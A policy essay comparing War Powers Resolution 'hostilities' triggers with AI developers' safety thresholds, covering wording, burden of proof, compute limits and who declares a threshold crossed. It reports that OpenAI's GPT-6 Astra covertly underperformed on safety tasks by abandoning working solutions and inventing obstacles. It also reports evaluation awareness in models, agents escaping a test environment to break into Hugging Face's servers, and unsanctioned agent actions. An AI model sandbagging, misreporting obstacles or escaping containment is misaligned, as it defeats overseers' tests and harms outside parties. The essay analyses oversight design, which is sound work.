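Outsiders can't check the full legal reasoning for the strikes either. Members of Congress and their staff could read the Justice Department's opinion in November 2025, but the administration has not published it. The American Civil Liberties Union was still suing for its release a year later, according to its *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

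Ma proposes defining hostilities to include situations in which American forces use lethal force or are subject to it, even in support of an ally. To decide whether hostilities are ongoing, Ma would have officials ask whether American forces risk harm from exchanges of fire and whether force is regularly used by or against them. These changes would cover the boat strikes and probably the Libyan drone strikes. Lawyers could still argue about what counts as "regular", but they would struggle to call more than 70 strikes in 14 months irregular.

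Koh's best reply is that a mechanical definition of "hostilities" would cut off operations that Congress never meant to stop. This is a real drawback, but the Resolution already lets Congress authorise an operation it supports. The dispute over the definition is largely about who has to win a vote. Under a broad definition, the president has to ask Congress for authorisation, while under a narrow one, opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

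### How AI companies word their thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. Some of its terms come with numbers or examples, and others depend entirely on someone's judgement.

| Threshold | Words that need judgement | What the policy pins down |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "significantly help"; "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Who gets the help: people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
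| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse; a team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs; a comparison with the best AI of 2023 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) | "highly relied on"; "moderate capacity"; "plausible" | No numbers |
| Automated research and development | "fully substitute"; "observe or expect"; "plausible" | Cost within a factor of five of human researchers; or a doubled rate of AI progress |

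Other developers have used similar language. The test in OpenAI's April 2025 framework was whether a model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what they could get without it. In Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, it was whether a model could "significantly assist" a poorly resourced actor. "Meaningful" and "significantly" have the same weakness as "hostilities". Two honest people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model meets the standard, and a company with a launch date has a reason to conclude that it doesn't.

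The footnotes on novel weapons improve on the Resolution. If Anthropic argued that a model gave no extra help because other models from 2026 give the same help, its own comparison with 2023 would undercut the argument. Congress could have blocked several of the arguments about Libya by putting a similar footnote in the statute.

The doubled rate of progress looks like the most precise of the thresholds. In Anthropic's worked example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

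Anthropic had to clarify the threshold in April 2026 because an earlier wording left it unclear whether AI had to double the pace of progress or only the productivity of researchers. Even the clearer version, though it sets an exact factor of two, requires someone to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and then judge whether automation plausibly explains much of the difference.

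Anthropic openly says that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is. Javits defended the vagueness of "hostilities" in much the same way. This is reasonable when a field is changing quickly, but it means that the company will settle the details when it has the most to lose from a strict reading. The details already matter, because in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

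### Ruling in and ruling out

Even a well-worded condition needs a rule for doubtful cases. A tripwire can fire only when someone shows that a model has crossed the threshold, or it can fire unless someone shows that the model has not.

Suppose a company's experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. A tripwire that fires only if they are 90% sure of a crossing would not fire, but on the same evidence, one that fires unless they can get the chance below 5% would. For any estimate between 5% and 90%, the outcome depends on which burden of proof the rule sets.

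The War Powers Resolution is closer to the first kind of rule. Imminent hostilities count only if the circumstances "clearly" indicate them, which favours a president who has doubts. For hostilities that have already begun, the statute sets no burden of proof, and presidents have behaved as if someone else had to prove that hostilities had begun.

Anthropic's policy in February 2026 was of the second kind for its AI research threshold, and the company was finding it increasingly hard to rule out a crossing. The current policy treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, which seems closer to a rule that requires proof. Words like "expect" and "plausible" soften this, since they let the company act on a forecast. But a lot now depends on how ready the company is to make that determination. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for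 safety, but only once a model is at a threshold.

If a company is required to rule out danger, it will be unable to do so for more and more models as they improve, including some that are harmless. If the consequence is a complete halt, the company will be under great pressure to weaken the rule or convince itself that a model is safe. A milder consequence makes caution easier to sustain. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

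The most recent example is from November 2026, when Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement on Mythos but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a step change in advance.

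Mowshowitz's doubt matters because "not yet" is reassuring only if abilities grow gradually. If each model is slightly better than the last, a company will see some models come close to the threshold and can prepare its safeguards. If ability jumps, a result well below the threshold for one model is weak evidence about the next, and the company may not learn that the next model has crossed the threshold until it has built the model and started using it internally.

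An early version of Anthropic's policy tried to address this with a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for models trained on a larger scale than the one tested. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that margin and could not confidently predict it with its techniques. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

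### Models that behave differently under test

The facts that start the War Powers clock do not change because someone is checking them, but a model may recognise a test and act differently, or it may perform below its ability for some other reason.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell if each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92. The study measured whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. These were 2025 models, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at recognising tests.

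OpenAI, a leading developer, has now published direct evidence of the second problem. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), it reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research into making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing, a difference of more than a third caused by how the work was described. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

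The drop went along with ethical doubts on the model's part, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The difference matters for a tripwire because testers can see a refusal and know they have learned nothing from the test, while covert underperformance leaves a low score that looks like a lack of ability. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company did not find its exact cause.

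The result shows that a score can depend heavily on how a model interprets the task's purpose. If the threshold on those tasks had been 13%, GPT-6 Astra would have scored both above and below it. The tasks didn't test for dangerous abilities, though, so the result doesn't show that any model has scored below a capability threshold this way.

A model that completes a hard and dangerous task in a well-designed test can do the task, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may not have tried, or may have an ability the testers didn't draw out. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one, although a cautious policy mostly needs them to show the lack.

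Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say there is a 20% chance that a model is over the line before anyone tests it. The test catches 95% of models that are over the line and never raises a false alarm. If the model gets a low score, the chance that it is over the line falls to about 1.2%:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 0.012

Now suppose that underperformance cuts the test's success rate from 95% to 65%. The same low score leaves a chance of about 8%:

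(0.2 × 0.35) / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8) ≈ 0.080

The score is the same in both cases, but a company that promised to get below 5% has kept its promise only in the first. To tell which case it is in, the company needs evidence about how often its models hold back, such as comparisons between their test scores and their performance in ordinary work.

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in writing. Its policy warns that AI may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". The limitations listed in the August report include that models' covert abilities may be stronger, and their awareness of being evaluated more common, than the company believes. The policy adds that once models are highly capable, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the company would have to consider whether they had tampered with the evidence. The August report already contains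 a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

### Counting computation instead

Lawmakers have partly avoided these problems by using a threshold that does not depend on a model's behavior. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California and other US states with such laws use 10²⁶, ten times as many. Crossing either threshold brings legal duties but does not by itself halt a model.

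For a standard language model, engineers can estimate the total before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 3 × 10²⁵, operations. That is three times the European line and less than a third of the American one.

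With a threshold on training computation, two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same answer, and the company knows in advance roughly where its model will fall. They can still disagree about details such as whether to count abandoned training runs or the computation used to generate training data. But a 10% difference matters only for models very close to the threshold, whereas a dispute over what counts as "hostilities" could decide almost any case.

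Computation is a poor measure of danger. A company can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and give it much of the large model's ability with far less computation. A model can also do better on a hard problem if the user lets it work for longer, and that computation happens after training. Conversely, a developer could use an enormous amount of computation on a model that is useless for making weapons.

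A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's worked example, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. Shortly after that, a developer could reproduce it below the European threshold. Legislators can lower the number, but they would have to keep lowering it, and each change would bring smaller companies under the law.

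### One model, three tests

Heron is an invented model with the 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens above. Its developer wants to know whether it has crossed a threshold for helping novices make biological weapons. The rule fires if Heron scores above 70% on the benchmark. It scores 62% with one attempt per question and 74% with the best of several attempts. A panel of experts then reads all the evidence and estimates a 40% chance that Heron would "significantly help" a novice.

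| Test | Version of the rule | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Benchmark | Above 70%, one attempt | No |
| Benchmark | Above 70%, best of several attempts | Yes |
| Judgement | Fires if experts are at least 90% sure of a crossing | No |
| Judgement | Fires unless experts put the chance below 5% | Yes |

The result of each test depends on a detail that a drafter could easily leave out. For compute, that detail is the threshold number, which legislators have to write down. For the benchmark it is the testing procedure, and for the expert panel it is the burden of proof. A developer that leaves the testing procedure or the burden of proof open can wait for the results and then decide whether the condition has been met, as two administrations did with "hostilities".

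Suppose the developer now trains a smaller model, Wren, on Heron's outputs, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Wren falls below both compute lines but gets the same results as Heron on the benchmark and from the expert panel. A rule based on compute alone would not cover Wren, even though Wren has Heron's abilities. If the rule uses compute only to decide which models need testing, Wren would not be tested either, unless the rule also covers models trained on the outputs of a model above the line.

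Finally, suppose Heron recognised the benchmark as a test and deliberately underperformed, when it could have scored 80% on a single attempt. The compute figures don't change, and the one-attempt benchmark doesn't fire when it should. The experts may do better if they also see Heron's ordinary laboratory work, where they might notice a gap between 62% and its usual standard. This is the best argument for keeping some human judgement in the condition, but it holds only if the experts are willing to report what they find.

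## Choosing who declares that the condition has been met

Even if experts find that a model is dangerous, a tripwire does not fire until whoever makes the declaration agrees that its condition has been met. The president makes that decision for the 60-day clock, and the company makes it under most frontier safety frameworks. Declaring the condition met would require either one to stop something it wants to continue.

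### A self-interested declarer

Suppose a company has to decide whether to halt a model that might cause a disaster. In this illustration, halting would cost the company *C* = $2 billion, and a disaster would cost society *L* = $500 billion. The company would bear a share *s* = 5% of the disaster's cost, or $25 billion, and other people would bear the rest.

If *p* is the probability that continuing leads to the disaster, the company expects to lose *p* × *s* × *L* by continuing. Halting is cheaper for the company when that exceeds *C*:

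p > C / (sL) = 2 / (0.05 × 500) = 8%

Society bears the whole loss, so it would want a halt much sooner:

p > C / L = 2 / 500 = 0.4%

Between 0.4% and 8%, the company continues when society would want it to stop. At 5%, a halt would cost $2 billion and avoid $25 billion of expected damage. But the company would bear only $1.25 billion of that damage, so it continues even if everyone there is honest and careful.

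The company's threshold is 20 times society's because the company bears a twentieth of the loss. A larger disaster would lower both thresholds but leave their ratio the same.

Reputation, liability and conscience all narrow the gap. The table adds each to the basic case, then combines them.

| What changes | Company halts above |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the basic case) | 8% |
| Reputation: customers would punish it with another $15 billion of losses after a disaster | 5% |
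| Liability: courts raise its share of the loss from 5% to 20% | 2% |
| Conscience: executives count each dollar that others lose as ten cents of their own | 2.8% |
| All three together | 1.3% |

Even with all three, the company's threshold is about three times society's. Liability is also capped, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Concern for reputation can even discourage a company from looking for warnings, if customers punish it mainly for ignoring one it knew about. Small fines have little effect. A guaranteed fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, would lower the basic threshold from 8% to 7.996%.

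The model leaves out some costs of halting. If users would lose another $3 billion, society's threshold rises to 1%. If a competitor would release a similar AI system anyway, so that halting removes only half the risk, both thresholds double. But the model also favors the company by assuming that the company estimates *p* correctly. A company that convinces itself the probability is half its true value won't halt until the true probability reaches 16%.

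A president is in a similar position, because stopping a war can look like a personal defeat, while soldiers, foreign civilians and taxpayers bear most of the harm from continuing it. The model also fits the only report to cite section 4(a)(1). Ford sent it when the *Mayaguez* operation was almost over, so starting the clock had almost no downside for him.

### Lebanon, 1983

Congress has started the clock itself only once, for the American Marines in Lebanon. They first went in August 1982, as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. Before they landed, Clement Zablocki, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to President Reagan that sending them would require a section 4(a)(1) report. According to the Congressional Research Service, Reagan sent three reports over the next year and never cited that paragraph. In the first he wrote that the agreement with Lebanon ruled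 out combat responsibilities, and in the second that the Marines would not engage in combat. He sent the third on 30 August 1983, after two Marines had been killed. The Reiss Center's researchers later judged from its contents that it described actual or imminent hostilities (*Report 19830830A*).

Members of Congress tried to start the clock without Reagan. Senator Robert Byrd proposed a finding that section 4(a)(1) applied. Representative Thomas Downey wanted to order Reagan to send the missing report. Representative Clarence Long tried to cut off money for the force after 60 days unless he sent the report. A House committee approved Long's amendment. The full House later rejected a similar one, but the committee's approval reminded the administration of what Congress could do.

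On 20 September Reagan and congressional leaders agreed on a compromise. He announced that he would sign it despite "substantial reservations" (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate passed it 54 to 46 and the House 253 to 156.

The U.S. Congress' *Multinational Force in Lebanon Resolution* (1983) stated that American forces were "now in hostilities" and set 29 August as the date on which section 4(a)(1) became operative. It also authorised the force to stay for 18 months after the law took effect on 12 October. Counting from Reagan's third report, the 60 days would have ended on 29 October 1983. Congress therefore started the clock and postponed its deadline by more than 17 months, to April 1985, in the same law.

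In return for Reagan's signature, Congress gave up the section 5(b) requirement that the Marines leave unless Congress acted. The new law let them stay without further action by Congress, and bringing them home early would take another law, which Reagan could veto. The law listed four events that would end the authorisation sooner, such as the withdrawal of all the other countries in the force, but heavier fighting and American casualties were not among them. Congress did get reports every three months instead of every six, limits on what the Marines could do, and a faster procedure for amending the law.

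Reagan conceded much less. He signed the first law to invoke the clock, but disputed its central finding in his signing statement (Reagan Library, 1983). He argued that "isolated or infrequent acts of violence" against American forces did not necessarily amount to hostilities, even if they caused casualties. He also refused to acknowledge that he would need authorisation after 60 days, or that the 18-month limit could change his constitutional authority.

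Reagan had made two softer promises in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Participation in the Multinational Force* (1983). He said he intended to ask Congress before any substantial expansion of the force, and to work with it if the Marines were needed for more than 18 months. He did not accept that the law required him to do either.

On 23 October, 11 days after Reagan signed, a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon. U.S. G.P.O.'s *Business Meeting, and Continuation of Pending Business* (1983) records a committee meeting on proposals to rescind the 18-month authorisation. The commentary printed with Reagan's *Statement on the Deployment of the Marines in Lebanon* (1984) describes "massive" pressure from Congress to withdraw. Reagan resisted at first, then announced on 7 February 1984 that the Marines would move to ships offshore. American participation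 ended by 30 March, more than a year before the deadline. The bombing and the pressure that followed seem to have done far more than the clock to end the deployment.

A strict 60-day limit starting in August 1983 would not have prevented the bombing either, because six days still remained when the attack came. An earlier declaration might have prevented it. If Congress had applied Zablocki's reasoning to the second group of Marines, who began arriving in September 1982, their 60 days would have ended that November, almost 11 months before the attack. Congress might have authorised them to stay, but it would have had to decide long before the bombing.

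Lebanon shows that a second party can declare the condition met when the first refuses to. But Congress needed either Reagan's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to put its finding into law, so Reagan could demand concessions in return for signing. An AI evaluator or regulator whose finding takes effect only if the company agrees should expect to make similar concessions.

### Two companies that acted on their own thresholds

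The model suggests that companies will avoid firing their own tripwires. In 2025 two of them did so anyway, on uncertain evidence.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that it had, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

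Before it had those results, and after releasing the previous model, the company had decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not testing showed a need. This is a useful precedent for other tripwires, because a company can commit more easily before it has a finished product waiting to launch.

As safeguards, Anthropic ran extra AI systems that checked what users asked and what the model answered. These added "moderate" computing costs and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the safeguards. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to it. Neither document gives a dollar figure for these measures. Anthropic launched the model and reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later found that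 the model didn't need them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the product as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was the first launch OpenAI had treated this way, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. OpenAI's *GPT-5* records that the company did the same for its next major model.

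OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model past it. Reagan, by contrast, treated attacks on the Marines in Lebanon as isolated events that need not add up to hostilities.

OpenAI's safeguards used computing power and made its product somewhat less useful. A fast system checked all of the product's traffic for biology, and a slower one then assessed whether the biology was dangerous. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of the slower system's alarms were false. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred blocking some safe uses to missing dangerous ones. It also needed human reviewers to ban users who tried to create biological threats. OpenAI still launched the product. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for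 acting without definitive evidence.

These cases are good evidence against the most pessimistic view, on which a company will never act on its own threshold until someone proves that it has crossed it. They are much weaker evidence that either company would halt a model, because safeguards cost far less. Suppose the company in the model could spend $50 million on safeguards that prevent 90% of the expected harm. It would gain from adding them when

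p > 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 × 500) ≈ 0.22%

So the same selfish company that won't halt when the risk is below 8% will add safeguards when it is about 0.2%. Once it has them, a halt can remove only the remaining tenth of the risk, so the company won't halt unless the original risk was above 80%. Society's threshold for a halt also rises, from 0.4% to 4%, if the safeguards really are that good. A company therefore has a strong incentive to believe that its safeguards work that well.

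A halt is also harder to declare because it affects every customer, while good safeguards affect only the few who ask about dangerous subjects. A company can also describe safeguards as a precaution and remove them later, which is much less embarrassing than withdrawing a product and admitting that it was dangerous. Both companies described their safeguards as precautionary and took the required action without making the finding. Presidents have done the reverse, describing hostilities in their reports without taking the action that should follow. The companies' approach is clearly better for public safety, but it doesn't show whether they would ever make a finding that required a halt.

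### Evaluators, regulators and safety officers

Unless designers remove the declarer altogether with an automatic trigger, they could give the job to someone who doesn't pay for the halt.

Outside evaluators are the obvious candidates, and they have a good record of finding problems. Before ChatGPT Agent's launch, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven general ways to get past the safeguards on early versions, and OpenAI fixed all seven. The *Oversight letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Casar's office credits the same institute with revealing in August 2026 that agents running on a newer OpenAI model had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services during tests.

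But evaluators usually test what the company lets them test. The British institute and its American counterpart tested ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards with specific queries that OpenAI provided. During some tests by SecureBio, another evaluator, the product apparently changed and began giving short, hurried answers, which lowered its scores. An evaluator that can't keep the product fixed during a test may struggle to defend any finding that the company dislikes.

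In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, after a similar pledge from Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI announced a pilot programme with four research groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of the groups, Transluce, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and would report to the company and the public.

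Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment, but welcomed it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. The programme's stated purpose is to give people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks, which is valuable but does not include the power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

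If evaluators had that power, they would need to care about both failing to declare when they should and declaring when they shouldn't. Hoping to be invited back would give them a reason not to declare, but if they lost nothing from a halt, they might declare too readily. In the model, such a declarer would halt at any probability above zero, while society's threshold is 0.4%.

A regulator doesn't lose sales when a product stops, and the law can let it demand records instead of negotiating for them. But it would still depend on the company for much of its technical knowledge, and the government that appoints it may want the AI industry to grow. A public body with the power to decide may also choose not to use it. In 1982 Judge Joyce Hens Green dismissed a lawsuit in which 29 members of Congress claimed that American advisers in El Salvador were in hostilities. She left the "subtleties of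 fact-finding" to Congress and the president, and noted that Congress had taken no action of its own. A law that has a regulator declare whether the condition has been met should therefore require a finding on each model by a fixed date, so that the regulator can't avoid deciding.

A board committee or safety officer inside the company would know much more than a regulator. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended treating ChatGPT Agent as high-capability, and the company followed its advice. But an organisation's leaders can overrule their advisers, as Obama did in 2011 when two senior government lawyers told him the Libya operation amounted to hostilities.

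The adviser may not be independent. Altman at first led the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI created in May 2024 to make recommendations (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). A former senior employee told the publication Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, whom the company had moved to another role, was at one point the only person at OpenAI with a safety-focused job "who was empowered at all" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

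A safety officer's finding would carry more force if it took effect unless the board overruled it in writing. Directors who wanted to continue the deployment would then have to put their names to that decision. The officer would also need protection from dismissal, or the company could replace anyone who made an unwelcome finding.

### Staff who speak out, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often learn of a danger first, but they have little power to act on it and a lot to lose. In 2024, some current and former staff of AI companies published a joint letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. This problem became more pressing in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

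The dismissals followed a serious incident that OpenAI revealed in July. It said a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the company's investigation.

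OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details in public. It alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

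The researchers give a different account. Korbak recalled being told, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and answered that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had been given this access for recruiting, that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

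Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and staff can break a rule while doing useful safety work. But the company hasn't published the evidence that would let outsiders check its account, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending themselves.

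The effect on other employees may not depend much on who is right. If they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably talk to evaluators less. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would be sensible even if every allegation against the researchers were true. A tripwire's rules should name a person outside the employee's chain of command who can receive a warning and must record a response.

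### How many declarers should have to agree

A designer can choose more than one declarer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an evaluator, a regulator and a safety officer each judge a model independently. Each recognises 60% of real crossings and wrongly declares a crossing for 10% of models that haven't crossed.

| Rule for firing the tripwire | Chance of firing after a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
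|---|---|---|
| Any one can declare | 94% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 65% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 22% | 0.1% |

Congress's situation in 1983 was close to the one in the table's bottom row. Both houses and Reagan had to agree that the 60-day clock had started for Lebanon, unless Congress could override a veto. Congress's findings that the clock had started for Grenada that year never became law.

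A company could let any one of the three declarers trigger temporary safeguards, since a false alarm would do limited damage, but require two of them for a full halt. The company should not be able to veto either action, or its own 8% threshold would again decide the outcome.

The percentages in the table assume that the three declarers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on tests that the company designed and ran, they will tend to miss the same crossings, and adding declarers will help much less. At least one of them should be able to run its own tests on the model.

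## Setting when the clock starts, stops and restarts

Declaring that the condition is met achieves little if the same person can stop the clock before the deadline. The War Powers Resolution sets out when the 60 days begin and how Congress can extend them, but it has no rule for a lull in the fighting, or for fighting that resumes after one. Presidents have used this gap by splitting a conflict into incidents with a separate clock for each, by finding, before time ran out, a statute that authorised the operation, and by declaring the hostilities over.

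### Splitting a conflict into incidents

In 1987, during the Tanker War phase of the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti oil tankers flying the American flag through the Persian Gulf. The Congressional Research Service lists six reports that President Reagan sent Congress on the Navy's clashes with Iranian forces.

| Date of clash | What happened | Days since the last one |
|---|---|---|
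| 21 September 1987 | American helicopters fired on an Iranian ship that was laying mines | – |
| 8 October 1987 | Helicopters returned fire at Iranian boats | 17 |
| 19 October 1987 | The Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit a tanker | 11 |
| 18 April 1988 | A larger battle followed when a mine damaged an American frigate | 182 |
| 3 July 1988 | An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people | 76 |
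| 12 July 1988 | Helicopters returned fire at Iranian boats near a tanker | 9 |

According to Just Security, Reagan treated each clash as a separate event and sometimes wrote that he "considered the matter closed". No clash lasted close to 60 days, so none could reach the deadline under that approach. If the first clash had started a single clock, the deadline would have been 22 November 1987. The last clash came 295 days after the first, while the escorts were still going on.

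This isn't absurd for the clash of April 1988, which followed six quiet months. It is much harder to defend for the first three, which took place within a month, in the same waters, against the same enemy, during the same escort mission. The United States later took the opposite position when that helped its case at the International Court of Justice. It argued that the court should judge American attacks on the oil platforms in light of Iran's whole "recurring pattern of attacks", not just the latest one.

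In Somalia in 1993, the Clinton administration relied on the gaps between clashes without declaring each clash over. Clinton reported on 10 June that American forces had joined fighting in Mogadishu, so the 60 days would have ended on 9 August. The State Department answered with the argument about "intermittent military engagements" described earlier. The battle in which 18 Americans died began on 3 October, 115 days after the report.

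President Biden went back to filing separate reports after American forces began retaliating against Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria in October 2023. The first strikes came on 26 October, and another round came 89 days later, on 23 January 2024. Anderson notes that Biden justified several rounds of strikes over several years this way. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls the technique "salami slicing".

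### Finding a statute before the deadline

President Obama also began by reporting operations against Islamic State one by one. His reports in the summer of 2014 covered an airdrop to relieve the siege of Mount Sinjar and strikes to protect the Mosul Dam, among other early operations. Just Security considers this a good-faith effort to report separate operations. By September, however, he was sending reports almost weekly, and they seemed to describe one continuous campaign.

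The 60 days, counted from the first report of strikes on 8 August, would have ended on 7 October. Obama switched to the 2001 authorisation on 23 September. Islamic State had grown out of the Iraqi branch of al-Qaeda, the group behind the September 11 attacks, but the two had publicly split earlier that year.

Statutory authorisation helps a president more than splitting up the conflict does, because it removes the deadline. A president who splits up the conflict has to reset the clock whenever fighting resumes.

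Trump had less statutory authority to cite in 2026. Officials in his first term had suggested that the 2001 authorisation might cover Iran, but they did not rely on it even for the strike that killed Qassem Soleimani. They instead cited the 2002 Iraq authorisation, which Congress repealed in late 2025, as Anderson recounts.

A new statute might have come from a funding request. In July 2026 the administration asked for $87.6 billion in extra funding, and Senator Lisa Murkowski asked whether it would treat a vote for the money as a vote for the war. According to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026), she cited a Justice Department opinion on the Kosovo campaign, which held that extra funding could satisfy the Resolution without separate authorising language. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said he would ask his lawyers.

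Section 8(a) of the Resolution is meant to prevent this. It bars inferring authority for hostilities from a spending law unless that law specifically authorises them and states that it is intended to do so. The Justice Department argued in its Kosovo opinion that one Congress can't bind a later one, which may authorise a war in whatever form it likes. An AI rule with exemptions is likely to have a similar problem. If the rule exempts research models, for example, a company near its deadline can relabel its model as a research model.

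### Declaring the war with Iran over

The third method is to say that the condition has ended. Obama's officials considered a version of it over Libya in 2011. According to Liberty Nation, an opinion site, one option was to briefly pause all military activity, after which the clock would start again from zero. Obama instead argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities.

Trump's first 60-day clock on Iran started with his report of 2 March 2026. On 7 April, day 36, he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. But the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. On 19 April, an American destroyer fired on an Iranian ship to disable it, and Marines came down from helicopters to seize it.

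Hegseth told Congress on 30 April, the day before the deadline, that "the 60-day clock pauses or stops in a ceasefire". The next day an unnamed official made a firmer claim, telling the defence news site TWZ that the hostilities had ended "for War Powers Resolution purposes" (*Iran Ceasefire Means Trump Needs No Congressional Approval To Continue War*). That qualification left room for them to continue for other purposes.

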